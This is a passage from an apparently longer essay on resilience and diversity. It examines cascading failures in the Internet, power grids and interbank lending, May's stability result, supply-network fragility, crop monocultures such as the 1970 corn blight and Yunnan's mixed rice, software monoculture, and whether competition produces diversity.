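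Internet engineers were not convinced that the Internet is scale-free. Willinger, Alderson and Doyle (2009), in *Mathematics and the Internet*, call the idea a myth that grew out of bad data. Maps of the Internet's routers, the machines that pass messages along, came from a tool that lists the addresses a message visits. One router can have several addresses and so appear as several routers. Some networks also hide their internal layout from the tool, which makes a system of many machines look like one enormous hub. Albert and colleagues used a map of organisations instead of routers, but Willinger and colleagues think the data behind that map were also too poor for the purpose.

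*A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) raises two further objections to the map of organisations. The first is that it is unrealistic to imagine an attacker removing a whole operator's network. This objection is weaker for accidents, since a flaw in an operator's own software can stop most of its machines, as happened at Microsoft in November 2026. The second is that two operators with a path between them on the map may have no commercial arrangement that lets traffic use it. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* points out that such maps also leave out how the Internet detects and reacts to a lost connection.

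Electricity grids allow a better test, because engineers can calculate where the current goes when part of a grid fails. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. When a node such as a substation failed, its current moved to other lines. Badly overloaded lines then switched off, shifting their current in turn, until the remaining lines could carry the current.

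Losing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72 per cent of an area's demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 5 per cent for the ten that carried the least. Albert and colleagues were therefore right that it matters a great deal which nodes fail. But an average area had about 730 nodes, so losing a random 1.4 per cent of them cut off a fifth of the demand. Overloads make a grid much less tolerant of random failures than the scale-free model suggests.

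The map of links was also a poor guide to the size of any one blackout. In many of the simulations, the blackout was very large even though an average node could still reach more than 90 per cent of the area's generators. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology*, which simulated attacks on three Internet maps, likewise showed that the number of links each node has is not enough to predict how well a network will hold up. Links between hubs, for instance, also help a network hold up.

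### Debts between banks

When a bank can't repay its debts, having more lenders spreads the loss across more banks and makes each one's share smaller. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in 2015 that the most stable pattern of lending depends on the size of the shock. If losses are small, the most stable network is one in which every bank borrows from every other, and the least stable is a ring, in which each bank borrows only from the next. Once losses pass a threshold, the fully linked network becomes as fragile as the ring, and a network of groups with only weak links between them is more stable.

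A much simpler example gives the same pattern. In it, twelve banks can each absorb a loss of $10 million. If one of them loses more than that on an outside investment, it fails and passes the excess on, in equal shares, to the banks that lent to it. The same rule applies to those banks, and depositors bear any losses the banks can't.

| First bank's loss | Failures in a ring of 12 | Failures with all 12 linked | Failures with two separate groups of 6 |
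|---|---|---|---|
| $55 million | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| $75 million | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| $140 million | 12 | 12 | 6 |

A loss of $75 million leaves $65 million to pass on. If eleven lenders share it, each loses about $6 million and survives, but if only five share it, each loses $13 million and fails. With a loss of $140 million, even eleven lenders lose nearly $12 million each, so the whole system fails. The threshold for the fully linked network is $120 million, the combined capital of the twelve banks.

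The total loss is the same whether or not the groups are separated. In the $140 million case with separate groups, the six failed banks absorb $60 million and their depositors lose the other $80 million. If all twelve banks are linked, depositors lose only $20 million, but every bank fails. As with identical and specialised banks, the choice depends on how likely extreme losses are and how much worse it is for every bank to fail.

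### May's warning about complexity

Ecologists used to believe that complex ecosystems were more stable than simple ones. In 1955 Robert MacArthur reasoned that a food web is more stable when energy can flow through it by more paths, which resembles the case for having several suppliers. Robert May, who later wrote about banks with Haldane, challenged the ecologists' belief in 1972.

May imagined n species, each of which would recover from a disturbance if it lived alone. Any two species interact with probability C, and the effects are random in size and equally likely to be helpful or harmful, with a typical strength of σ. If n is large, the whole system almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if

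σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is greater than 1. The 1 stands for the rate at which each species recovers by itself. With 100 species and one pair in ten interacting, σ has to be below about 0.32. With 400 species it has to be below about 0.16. As the web grows, each species feels more pushes from the others, until they overwhelm its own tendency to recover.

Real food webs aren't random. When foxes eat rabbits, the foxes gain and the rabbits lose, and opposite effects like these damp disturbances. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) describes later work that adds this to May's condition, which becomes σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the correlation between two species' effects on each other. If ρ is −0.5, the web can hold four times as many species as it could at ρ = 0 before it becomes unstable. Thorne regards May's result as true of systems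 without structure and thinks the useful question is which structures let a system stay stable as it grows.

Field data don't show that complexity is generally harmful. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016) found no relationship between complexity and stability in real ecosystems. Other studies have found both positive and negative correlations between the variety of living groups and stability, according to *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability*. These results might not have surprised May. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) calls his 1972 paper "something of a polemic", meant to make people look harder for whatever keeps real ecosystems stable.

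May's species also weren't substitutes for one another, so the result is not evidence against keeping a backup, though it is a good reason not to assume that variety brings stability. A second supplier that is independent of the first adds protection. Twenty suppliers that lend to one another and buy one another's parts also add protection, but they create more routes along which failures can spread.

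### A supply network on the edge

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) showed in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* that a small shock can make an economy collapse even if its manufacturers have two suppliers of every part.

In the model, every firm needs m different parts and has n possible suppliers of each. The parts are made to order, like the engines for a particular aircraft, so a firm can't quickly buy them elsewhere. Each link between a supplier and a customer works with probability x. It might fail because a shipment is late or the supplier misunderstood the order. The suppliers need parts of their own, and so do their suppliers, back through many layers to firms that need only ordinary goods.

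Let r be the chance that a firm can produce. A particular supplier delivers only if it can produce and the link works, which has probability xr. All n suppliers of a part let the firm down with probability (1 − xr)ⁿ, so it gets that part with probability 1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ, and it needs all m parts. In a very long chain a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so r is the same for both:

r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

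One solution is always r = 0, where no firm can produce because its suppliers cannot produce either. If each firm needs two parts and has two suppliers for each, a solution above zero exists only when x is at least 27/32, or about 0.844. At that value 79 per cent of firms can produce, but at any lower value production collapses to zero.

The equation describes an endless chain, which is an idealisation. Applying the same formula one layer at a time gives the figures for a chain of ten layers:

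| Chance that a link works | Firms producing after ten layers | Firms producing in an endless chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 83% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 0% |

With ten layers, the cliff becomes a steep slope. A drop in x from 0.90 to 0.85 cuts production by a tenth, but a further drop to 0.80 halves what remains. Ten layers is a plausible assumption. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota reportedly traced its suppliers to the tenth level and identified 400,000 items without finishing the job.

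More suppliers help. With three suppliers of each part instead of two, the threshold falls to about 0.65, and about 68 per cent of firms can still produce at that threshold. But products also get more complicated, and if firms need three parts and have two suppliers of each, the threshold rises to about 0.90.

The cliff disappears if firms need only one made-to-order part. With two suppliers of that part, production declines smoothly to zero as x falls to 0.5. The cliff also disappears if firms can order from whichever suppliers are working, as in an ordinary market. In that case, 92 per cent of firms can produce even when x is 0.80. So being able to switch suppliers quickly, which premise 5 depends on, can matter more than how many suppliers a firm has signed up in advance.

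The economy in this model consists of countless small firms, so a problem at one firm does little harm. The danger comes from anything that makes every link slightly less reliable, such as a credit squeeze, congested ports or a pandemic.

### Why firms stop at the edge

Firms can make their links more reliable, for instance by visiting a supplier's factory or querying odd instructions. Each firm does this until further effort would cost more than it adds to profit. But a firm's reliability also benefits its customers and their customers, and the firm doesn't take all of that benefit into account, so every firm invests less in reliability than would be best for the economy.

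This explains why links are too weak, but not why they are so close to the threshold. When business becomes less profitable, firms cut back on this effort and x falls. Near the threshold, a tiny further fall in x stops many firms from producing. Those that can still produce have fewer competitors and earn more. Their suppliers have also become less dependable, so a second working link is worth more to them. Both changes give firms a reason to stop cutting back, so the economy settles almost exactly at the threshold over a range of profit levels. Elliott and colleagues prove this for firms that need at least three parts, and their numerical tests suggest that it also holds for two.

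A planner who set the effort x for every firm would never choose that point, because a little more effort by all of them would raise output enormously. But small subsidies are unlikely to achieve the planner's solution, because firms at that point respond by spending less of their own money on reliability. More of them produce in normal times, but a small shock can still stop them all from producing.

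Elliott and colleagues think that large, permanent subsidies could move an economy away from the edge of collapse, as could limits on competition, such as stronger patents. The case for limiting competition is a problem for premise 7, that competition supplies the diversity, because in their model new competitors reduce profits and so give every firm less reason to invest in reliable links. Quick emergency help, such as sending soldiers to fill in for missing transport workers, could also work, and if such emergencies were rare, firms wouldn't invest much less in anticipation of that help.

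Nobody seems to have measured how close real supply networks are to an edge of this kind. There is better evidence that stoppages spread when a product needs every one of its parts. In 1998, strikes at General Motors parts plants closed 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants, costing the company an estimated $2.83 billion. But a strike is a large shock in one place, so this case doesn't test the model's more unusual prediction that a slight weakening everywhere can do as much damage.

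### Dividing a system into modules

Neither centralising nor decentralising a system makes it safe from every shock. A network with hubs can lose many ordinary nodes with little harm, provided overloads don't spread, but losing a hub damages it badly. Elliott and colleagues' supply network has no hubs and can survive any single failure, but a slight weakening of every link can stop it. Baran had good reason to avoid hubs because he was planning for an enemy who would choose the targets. But a few hubs are easier to guard than thousands of ordinary nodes, and Hines and colleagues conclude that defending the busiest and best-connected substations is probably a cost-effective way to protect a grid.

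The usual remedy for failures that spread is modularity, which means dividing a system into groups with many links within them and few between them. In May's example, a community of 12 species is almost never stable if 15 per cent of the possible interactions occur, scattered at random. If the same number of interactions occur entirely within three separate groups of four, all three groups are stable 35 per cent of the time. Each group therefore has about a 70 per cent chance of being stable, so the chance that all three are unstable is about 3 per cent.

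In a supply chain, a stock of parts can limit the spread of failures, as a gap between groups can. If links work 80 per cent of the time, only 42 per cent of firms can produce after ten layers. But if the firms halfway along have enough stock to keep producing whatever their suppliers do, 74 per cent of firms at the end can produce.

Dividing a network into modules has drawbacks. Inventories tie up money and warehouse space. A $75 million shock caused six failures among banks split into two separate groups, whereas twelve linked banks could have shared the loss with only one failure. Barriers that stop trouble from spreading into a group also keep out help, so modularity makes large disasters less likely but makes some moderate ones worse.

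Designers can also easily leave modules linked by mistake. AWS had divided its cloud into regions, but all of them relied on Northern Virginia to check one type of Redshift login. Even complete separation gives no protection if all the modules share a flaw and the same event triggers it.

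## Shared weaknesses in crops and computers

A disease spreads through a crop when plant after plant shares the same weakness, and a malicious program can spread through identical computers in much the same way. People who warn about monocultures in computing usually start with the example of farming. Crops also provide better evidence than computers do, because researchers can grow mixed and unmixed plots side by side and measure the disease in each.

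### The corn blight of 1970

Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two kinds of corn, and must stop the plants that bear the seed from pollinating themselves. Workers used to pull off the tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, companies saved that labour by using plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which produce no usable pollen. Seeds get their cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, from the mother plant, so the hybrids inherited the Texas type. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of American corn contained it, according to Bauer in *The Corn Blight Problem*.

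The companies did not know that this cytoplasm made corn unusually vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Until then the blight had been a minor disease in the United States. The problem appeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. In 1970 the new strain spread north from Florida and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. In July, forecasters expected an average of 83.1 bushels an acre. By December they put the harvest at 71.7, about 14 per cent less, and some farmers lost nearly everything.

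The blight's share of this loss is uncertain. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* attributes a loss of about 16 per cent, worth about $8 billion in today's money, to the epidemic, but Bauer thinks drought caused part of the shortfall. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) points out that the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 reduced national yields by more, but still blames genetic uniformity for the 1970 drop, saying the weather that year was fine. Bauer's account contradicts that claim about the weather, though the drought in the western Corn Belt also kept the blight from developing there.

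Even if the blight caused the whole shortfall, the loss equalled only about a sixth of the vulnerable corn. The disease needed a vulnerable plant, a fungus able to attack it, and warm, damp weather, which not every area had. In 1971 the fungus returned, and the amount of resistant seed farmers managed to plant was only somewhat higher than expected. But the summer was cool and dry, and yields were the highest on record. The share of a crop with a common weakness therefore limits the possible damage but is a poor predictor of the actual damage.

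Farmers recovered quickly because breeders could go back to corn with normal cytoplasm, which they still had. By 1972 the new strain was no longer a problem, according to an article that Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog quotes. The diversity that mattered most here was in the breeders' stocks, where it served as the spare capacity that premise 5 requires.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* argues that the epidemic was bad luck, not a blunder by the breeders. That may be fair to the breeders, but it hardly weakens the case for diversity, because that case is based on failures that people don't foresee (premise 1).

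The epidemic also shows that the members of a monoculture can have little in common. Seed companies had put the cytoplasm into many different hybrids, although Rosenzweig describes the farmers as growing "the same variety". A farmer who bought two of these hybrids to be safe would probably have had the same weakness in both.

### Mixed rice in Yunnan

The best-known field trial of crop diversity took place in Yunnan, in south-western China. Farmers there grow a sticky (glutinous) rice that sells for a high price but is very susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease that attacks the leaves and the branches that carry the grain. Zhu Youyong and colleagues describe the trial in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001).

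In their first attempt, in 1997, the researchers planted different varieties in neighbouring fields, but the susceptible rice still became severely diseased. Farmers elsewhere in the same county had sometimes mixed varieties within a field since about 1983, so they changed the design and planted one row of sticky rice between every four rows of a more resistant hybrid. This worked so well that the researchers adopted it.

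In 1998 the researchers extended the method to all 812 hectares of rice fields in five townships. At 15 sites they compared a mixed plot with a plot of each variety alone. Blast was 94 to 99 per cent less severe on the sticky rice in the mixed plots. The hybrid had much less blast to begin with. On it, blast was 1 to 25 per cent less severe in the mixed plots in 1998 and 59 per cent less severe on average in 1999, when the trial covered 3,342 hectares and the farmers didn't spray the leaves against blast.

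The mixed fields also yielded 826 to 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than the hybrid alone. But less disease can't explain all of this gain, because the farmers planted the hybrid at its usual density and added the sticky rice in between.

Mixing crop varieties slows a fungal disease in two main ways. The first is dilution, since a mixed field has fewer susceptible plants and more of the spores land on plants they can't infect. The second is a barrier effect, as resistant plants between the susceptible ones catch spores on the way. Susceptible plants are also farther apart, which helps because the density of spores drops steeply with distance from the plant that released them.

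Small changes in the number of plants that each infected plant infects compound quickly. Suppose each infected plant in a field of susceptible rice infects three others a week. One infected plant then leads to 3⁵, or 243, new infections in the fifth week. If two thirds of the plants are replaced with resistant ones, and two thirds of the spores land on those, each infected plant infects only one other. The fifth week then brings one new infection, a reduction of more than 99 per cent.

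This benefit is stronger than in the earlier example of four designs, where splitting the users left the expected loss unchanged. A contagious disease makes each plant's risk depend on its neighbours, so mixing can reduce the average loss as well as the chance of losing everything. Diversity can then be worthwhile even if losses aren't convex.

Yunnan may have been an unusually favourable case. The sticky rice and the hybrids belong to different subspecies, and *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests that each may have had its own specialised strains of blast, which did poorly on the other. Mixing varieties doesn't always work so well:

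- *Optimizing Plant Disease Management in Agricultural Ecosystems Through Rational In-Crop Diversification* describes the results of field studies as inconsistent. In its own trials, mixtures reduced late blight more when the varieties differed more in resistance.
- *Optimizing Clubroot Management and the Role of Canola Cultivar Mixtures* explains that diseases carried in soil spread fewer times in a season than those carried by wind, which gives dilution less to work on.
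- *Mix and manage* found less blast on average in mixed wheat, but the mixtures tended to have more of another leaf disease.
- *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility* tested 201 pairs of varieties in pots, before the disease could spread from plant to plant. Having a different neighbour made wheat 10 to 16 per cent less susceptible on average, but it made rice 4 to 12 per cent more susceptible.

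The last result makes it seem more likely that Yunnan succeeded by slowing the spread of infection, since the mixed rice in the pots was, if anything, easier to infect.

### The case against Windows

Microsoft's Windows made up 94 per cent of the comparable consumer software sold in the United States in 2002. The following year, Geer and colleagues argued that its dominance endangered national security. They thought governments could protect a few unique targets, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, with enough money and training. Home and office computers worried them more, because there were so many and their owners knew little about security. A worm, a program that copies itself between computers, could infect nearly all of them because nearly all had the same flaws, and adding more computers of the same kind would not help.

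They also thought that Windows had more flaws than its competitors. They estimated that it contained four to six times as much code and assumed that flaws increase with the square of the amount of code, so they calculated that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. The figure came from a rule of thumb, not a count of actual flaws.

They wanted Microsoft to publish the details that rivals needed to make compatible products, and to offer programs such as Office on other systems. They did not propose splitting the company into an operating-system business and an applications business, because they thought that would only create two monopolies. They also suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

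Critics replied that market share couldn't be the main problem. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) observed that Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's server software, and that BIND and sendmail were more widespread than any Microsoft product on the Internet, yet none of them had suffered comparable worms. It blamed shoddy programming and attackers' dislike of Microsoft. This slightly overstated the contrast, since worms had spread through BIND in 2001 and Apache servers in 2002, though they did much less damage than the worst Windows worms. Both market share and code quality matter, because careful programming makes flaws rarer and a monoculture makes each flaw more harmful.

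Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, had second thoughts by 2010. Schneier argued in *Software Monoculture* that computers with the same operating system are less alike than cloned potatoes because their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates differ. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion potential victims. But this example is weaker than it looks, because Storm spread mainly through deceptive emails, which many people didn't fall for.

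WannaCry, a worm that needed no such help, is a better test. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 Windows computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Geer and colleagues were right that one flaw could interrupt essential services in many places at once. But the worm reached only a very small fraction of the world's Windows computers, partly because Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

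Computers also differ from crops in ways that make dilution less effective. A fungus makes a limited number of spores, and most land nearby. A worm can try computers all over the world, and a failed attempt takes almost no time or computing power. If half of all computers ran another system, a fast worm might take somewhat longer to spread but still reach most of the vulnerable half. The other half would be safe, so diversity would limit the damage but do little to protect the computers that had the flaw.

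### One basket, well guarded

A stronger argument for uniformity is that it makes computers easier to look after. Technicians can test a fix once and install it everywhere, and they are more likely to notice strange behaviour on a system they know well. Schneier thinks one system set up by experts is far safer than two set up by people who know them less well.

The savings from using a single system can improve security enough to cancel out the benefit of diversity. Suppose an organisation can run two systems, each used by half its staff and each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year. If it puts everyone on one system and spends the savings on security, the chance of a breach falls to 0.5 per cent, which halves the expected share of staff affected. Even if harm grows with the square of the share affected, the expected harm is almost equal, at 0.00505 for two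 systems and 0.005 for one. The organisation would prefer two systems only if it gave even more weight to large breaches.

Uniformity makes corrections easier to install, but someone still has to install them. Geer and colleagues point out that a correction had been available for six months when the Slammer worm struck. Some owners didn't know how to install it, and others ran systems so important that they were afraid to change anything.

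In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith compares a company's computers to an airline's planes. Airlines standardise their fleets because it makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain. They don't buy as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one type.

This is sensible for one airline, partly because its passengers can fly with another if a defect grounds its fleet. They couldn't if every airline had bought the same plane. The proposed limit of 50 per cent applied to a whole industry or government, so each hospital or agency could still have used a single system as long as they didn't all choose the same one. That would have avoided much of the cost that Schneier and Aucsmith had in mind, though not the cost of making different systems work together.

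Diversity between organisations is less useful if no other organisation can do the same job. A country's only land registry may keep working when other offices are down if it runs on an unusual operating system. But if the registry fails, nobody can register a sale, whatever systems other offices use. Two registries on different systems could back each other up only if they applied the same rules and kept the same records.

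Governments did not widely adopt the limit. Rosenzweig, who has worked for clients with an interest in how organisations buy software, reported in 2021 that Microsoft supplied about 85 per cent of the US government's office software. He accepts that uniformity is worth the risk for most users, but not for national defence.

A limit on operating systems would also miss weaknesses in smaller components. *OpenSSL*, a 2014 post by chicksdaddy on the technology site Slashdot, reported that Geer was still warning about monocultures, and called OpenSSL their new face. OpenSSL is a free encryption library that many suppliers build into their products. Like the Texas cytoplasm, it could give apparently different products the same flaw.

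### When any breach is enough

Whether ten systems are safer than one depends on what an attacker gains by breaking into one of them. Suppose each system serves an equal share of users and has a 1 per cent chance of a breach, independently of the others.

| Number of systems | Expected share of systems breached | Chance that all are breached | Chance that at least one is breached |
|---|---|---|---|
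| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 100 billion billion | 9.6% |

With n systems, each with a breach probability of p, the last column gives the chance of at least one breach, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a breach harms only the users of that system, diversity leaves the expected loss unchanged but protects against losing everything, as with the four designs. If a single breach harms everyone, moving from one system to ten raises the risk from 1 per cent to 9.6 per cent. The same formula applies to the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many people can harm everybody by acting alone.

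Storing copies of a hospital's patient records on more systems makes the records harder to destroy but easier to steal. If ten systems each hold a full copy, a thief needs to break into only one to read the records, but a vandal has to break into all ten to destroy them. If each system instead holds a different tenth of the records, a thief who breaks into one can read only that tenth, but a vandal who does so can destroy it permanently.

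The economist Jack Hirshleifer named these two situations in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). If every landowner on a low-lying island builds a stretch of the sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so protection depends on the weakest link. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough, so protection depends on the best shot.

More variety makes the worst system worse and the best one better. Suppose each system's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The quality of one system chosen at random averages 50. Among ten, the worst averages about 9 and the best about 91. Diversity therefore helps when one good system is enough and hurts when one bad system can ruin the result.

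Schneier treats a network as roughly as secure as its least secure part. Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, likewise says that diversity reduces the risk of one catastrophic failure by adding more places to attack. This is a good argument against running many systems inside one company if a breach of any of them opens the way to the rest. It is much weaker for companies with separate networks, since an attacker who gets into one bank doesn't automatically get into another.

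The table also exaggerates the protection against total loss because, as with backup units, some breaches will have a shared cause, such as a flaw in a component that all ten systems use. However, a system with a tenth of the users is a less attractive target, so attackers may try less hard to break it. A small system loses this advantage if many people switch to it for safety.

### Different copies of the same program

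A supplier can create some diversity by making each copy of its product slightly different. The computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed this for software in 1997, with biological diversity as their model. The most common version is address space layout randomisation, which major operating systems now include. Each time a program starts, the operating system loads the program's parts at random places in memory. The program still works, but an attack that depends on finding something in a particular place will usually fail.

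If there are 65,536 equally likely layouts, an attack that works on only one of them would succeed on about 15 out of a million computers at the first attempt. The protection is weaker if attackers can make many attempts or find out the layout. Varying the layout avoids most of the drawbacks that critics of diversity complain about, because users don't have to learn a second system and technicians can still install the same fixes on every machine.

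Japanese plant breeders did something similar with rice. Koizumi, in the same volume as the Yunnan trial, describes how they repeatedly crossed the popular variety Sasanishiki to produce lines that were almost identical except for their blast-resistance genes. From 1997 farmers planted a mixture of four lines, which they could still sell as a single kind of rice. They needed to spray the mixture against blast only once, instead of the usual four or five times.

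This kind of diversity works only against the threats its designers had in mind. Randomising the memory layout doesn't correct the program's mistakes, so every copy can still give the same wrong answer or, as with CrowdStrike's faulty file, crash. Even a blocked attack often crashes the program, which keeps the attacker out but may leave a hospital without its records. The Japanese rice lines differ in their resistance to blast but are still Sasanishiki in nearly every other way, so another disease that attacks one will probably attack them all.

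## Whether competition produces diversity

A single company can create diversity without competitors, as when an operating system gives every computer a different memory layout. Lynn and other critics of monopoly, however, expect diversity to come mainly from competition (premise 7). If they are right, a government that wants dependable supplies of drugs or software should block mergers and perhaps break up the largest firms. Otherwise, those measures could leave it with several companies that all fail at the same time.

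### The case for competition

Firms that compete for the same customers have a reason to try methods their rivals haven't tried. Suppose nobody knows how to make a new vaccine, and each plausible method has a 40 per cent chance of working. If three firms each try a different method, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). A monopolist could pay for three teams too, but its managers may prefer to back the method they already believe in. The gain depends on the firms choosing different methods. If all three pick the same one, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the chance is only 40 per cent.

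Competition also gives customers an alternative when one supplier fails. In January 1990 a software fault disrupted AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States for nine hours. Callers who knew the access code for a rival such as MCI or Sprint could dial it first to send their call through that company's network.

Finally, a government can more easily let a firm fail if other firms can serve its customers, and a firm that expects no rescue has more reason to be careful. But this requires that the other firms don't fail at the same time. Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner, writing for VoxEU, point out that regulators can't let a large number of banks fail at once. If a bank that is too big to fail is split into ten identical ones, all ten could get into trouble together, and the government would still have to rescue them.

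Macroresilience's *Diversity and the Political Economy of Banking* quotes the economist Luigi Zingales on lobbying in the years when American law kept commercial banks, investment banks and insurers apart. The three industries wanted different things from politicians, so their lobbying partly cancelled out. That would presumably not happen with ten identical banks, because they would want the same things.

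### Resilience in competition law

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conversation with Lina Khan* that "concentration of production can also concentrate risk", using the infant formula shortage as her example. Lynn made a similar case in Senate testimony in 2024.

On 30 April 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines that would let it consider resilience and security of supply when judging mergers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC proposes wide-ranging reform of merger guidelines* (2026). "Today, resilience matters more," the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, wrote in The Economist, as quoted in Loyens & Loeff's *A new playbook for EU merger control*. The Commission expected to adopt a final version in the last quarter of 2026, according to Mondaq's *A new playbook for M&A in the EU*.

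Resilience can be an argument for a merger as well as against one. Frontier Economics' *Supply chain resilience moves up the merger control agenda* observes that some mergers leave customers with fewer suppliers to fall back on, while others help firms withstand shocks. Under the European draft, companies could present added resilience as a benefit of merging, and the Commission would require the same standard of evidence for the benefit as for the harm. McDermott's *A new era for EU merger control* explains that the companies would have to show that the benefit is verifiable, depends on the merger and helps consumers.

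Suppose two drug makers with one plant each want to merge. The combined company might keep both plants and shift production between them when one floods, perhaps faster than two rivals could arrange it. Or it might close one plant to save money, a common reason for merging. The market shares are the same in both cases, so a competition authority concerned with resilience has to ask what will happen to the plants.

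Competition law also can't reach every fragile market. For example, ten carmakers can all buy a valve from the same factory without breaking competition law. OECD's *National security considerations in competition enforcement* (2026) says that some security concerns fall outside competition analysis and may belong with governments or specialised bodies. Digital Watch's *OECD examines national security limits in competition enforcement* summarises the position as being that competition authorities should weigh a security concern only where it amounts to an effect on competition.

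### Why rivals become alike

The economist Harold Hotelling showed in 1929 why competitors may end up close together. In the usual retelling, two ice-cream sellers charge the same price on a beach 100 metres long, and everyone walks to the nearer one. Bathers would walk least if the sellers stood at 25 and 75 metres. But the seller at 25 metres can win nearly three quarters of the beach by moving to 74. Each keeps moving to get between the other and most of the customers, until both stand in the middle. Each still has half the trade, but bathers at the ends walk twice as far.

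Sellers who can change their prices have a reason to move apart again, because standing side by side starts a price war. Competition can therefore make firms more different or more alike. Even when it makes them different, it rewards the differences that customers notice. A carmaker may give its cars a distinctive shape and still buy the same piston rings as its rivals, because drivers don't choose cars for their piston rings.

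Competition can also remove differences by rewarding whichever strategy currently earns most. According to Macroresilience, implicit government support and capital rules left banks with one best strategy, which was to borrow heavily and hold highly rated assets, and banks that did anything else fell behind. Goodhart and Wagner add that regulators spread "best practice" in managing risk, so banks react to a shock in the same way.

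Hedge funds compete fiercely under much lighter rules than banks, and they have copied one another too. According to Goodhart and Wagner in VoxEU, one fund's sales in August 2007 pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held. Those funds then sold as well, and the losses spread. Light regulation and many competitors evidently weren't enough to keep the funds' portfolios different.

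Suppliers that start out independent can also come to share a part. NASA arranged for three companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station, so that technical trouble at one would not cut off deliveries. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, delays have left the first flight of Sierra Space's Dream Chaser uncertain. The other two craft, SpaceX's Dragon and Northrop Grumman's Cygnus, now both launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket.

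Cygnus used to launch on its own rocket, the Antares, which relied on Russian engines and a first stage built in Ukraine. Northrop Grumman lost access to both after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. While it develops a new rocket, the company has been buying launches on its competitor's Falcon 9. In July 2024 a Falcon 9 failed while carrying satellites, and the rocket was grounded for about two weeks. A much longer grounding would have held up both of NASA's working American cargo craft.

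### Who pays for a backup

A company deciding whether to pay for a backup usually counts only its own losses. Suppose four drug makers buy an ingredient from the same plant, and each has an expected loss of $20 million in sales over the next ten years from the plant failing. A second plant would prevent these losses but costs $30 million. No maker will build it alone, even though it would save the four of them $80 million in total. A monopolist that made all of the drug would face the whole $80 million loss and would build the plant.

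This picture of the prudent monopolist is partly true. The Bell System, which dominated American telephone service until its break-up in 1984, designed its electronic exchanges to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years. Regulators let it recover the cost of this reliability through its charges, so it had little reason to skimp.

But a monopolist doesn't bear its customers' losses. If a shortage also costs patients an expected $200 million, a second plant would be worth building for up to $280 million, yet the monopolist would pay at most $80 million. It might not pay even that, because some of its customers have nowhere else to go and will wait and buy later. If half the lost sales come back, the monopolist's expected loss falls to $40 million.

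A competitor, by contrast, can profit from being the only one still working. If one of the four makers could earn an extra $15 million by serving its rivals' customers during the shortage, a second plant would be worth $35 million to it, more than the plant would cost. The economists Enrico Perotti and Javier Suarez argued similarly in 2002 that a bank that expects to take over its failed rivals' business has a reason to stay prudent. Such a bank also has a reason to avoid the risks its rivals are taking.

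Bailouts, price controls and contracts that stop a surviving supplier from charging more all weaken this incentive. Secrecy about quality weakens it too. An FDA-led task force concluded in 2019 that drug shortages persist partly because the market doesn't reward makers for dependable factories. Hospitals generally can't tell which factory is more likely to break down, so they buy the cheaper product, and a maker that spends more on reliability can't recover the money.

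### Thin profits and bank failures

The longest debate among economists about competition and safety has been over banking. Deposit insurance encourages banks to gamble because depositors no longer care how risky their bank is. Michael Keeley (1990) wanted to explain why American bank failures had become so common in the 1980s, when this insurance had existed since the 1930s. He argued that limits on competition had long made a bank's licence valuable, and that owners were careful because they would lose the licence if the bank failed. In his account, increased competition made the licence less valuable, which gave owners less reason to be careful.

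For example, suppose a bank with $10 million of its owners' capital can make a bet that gains $30 million half the time and loses $60 million the other half. On average the bet loses $15 million. But if the bet loses, the owners lose only their capital and the bank's future profits, and the deposit insurer pays the other $50 million. If those future profits are worth $5 million, the owners gain $7.5 million on average by betting. If they are worth $50 million, the owners lose $15 million on average, so they don't make the bet.

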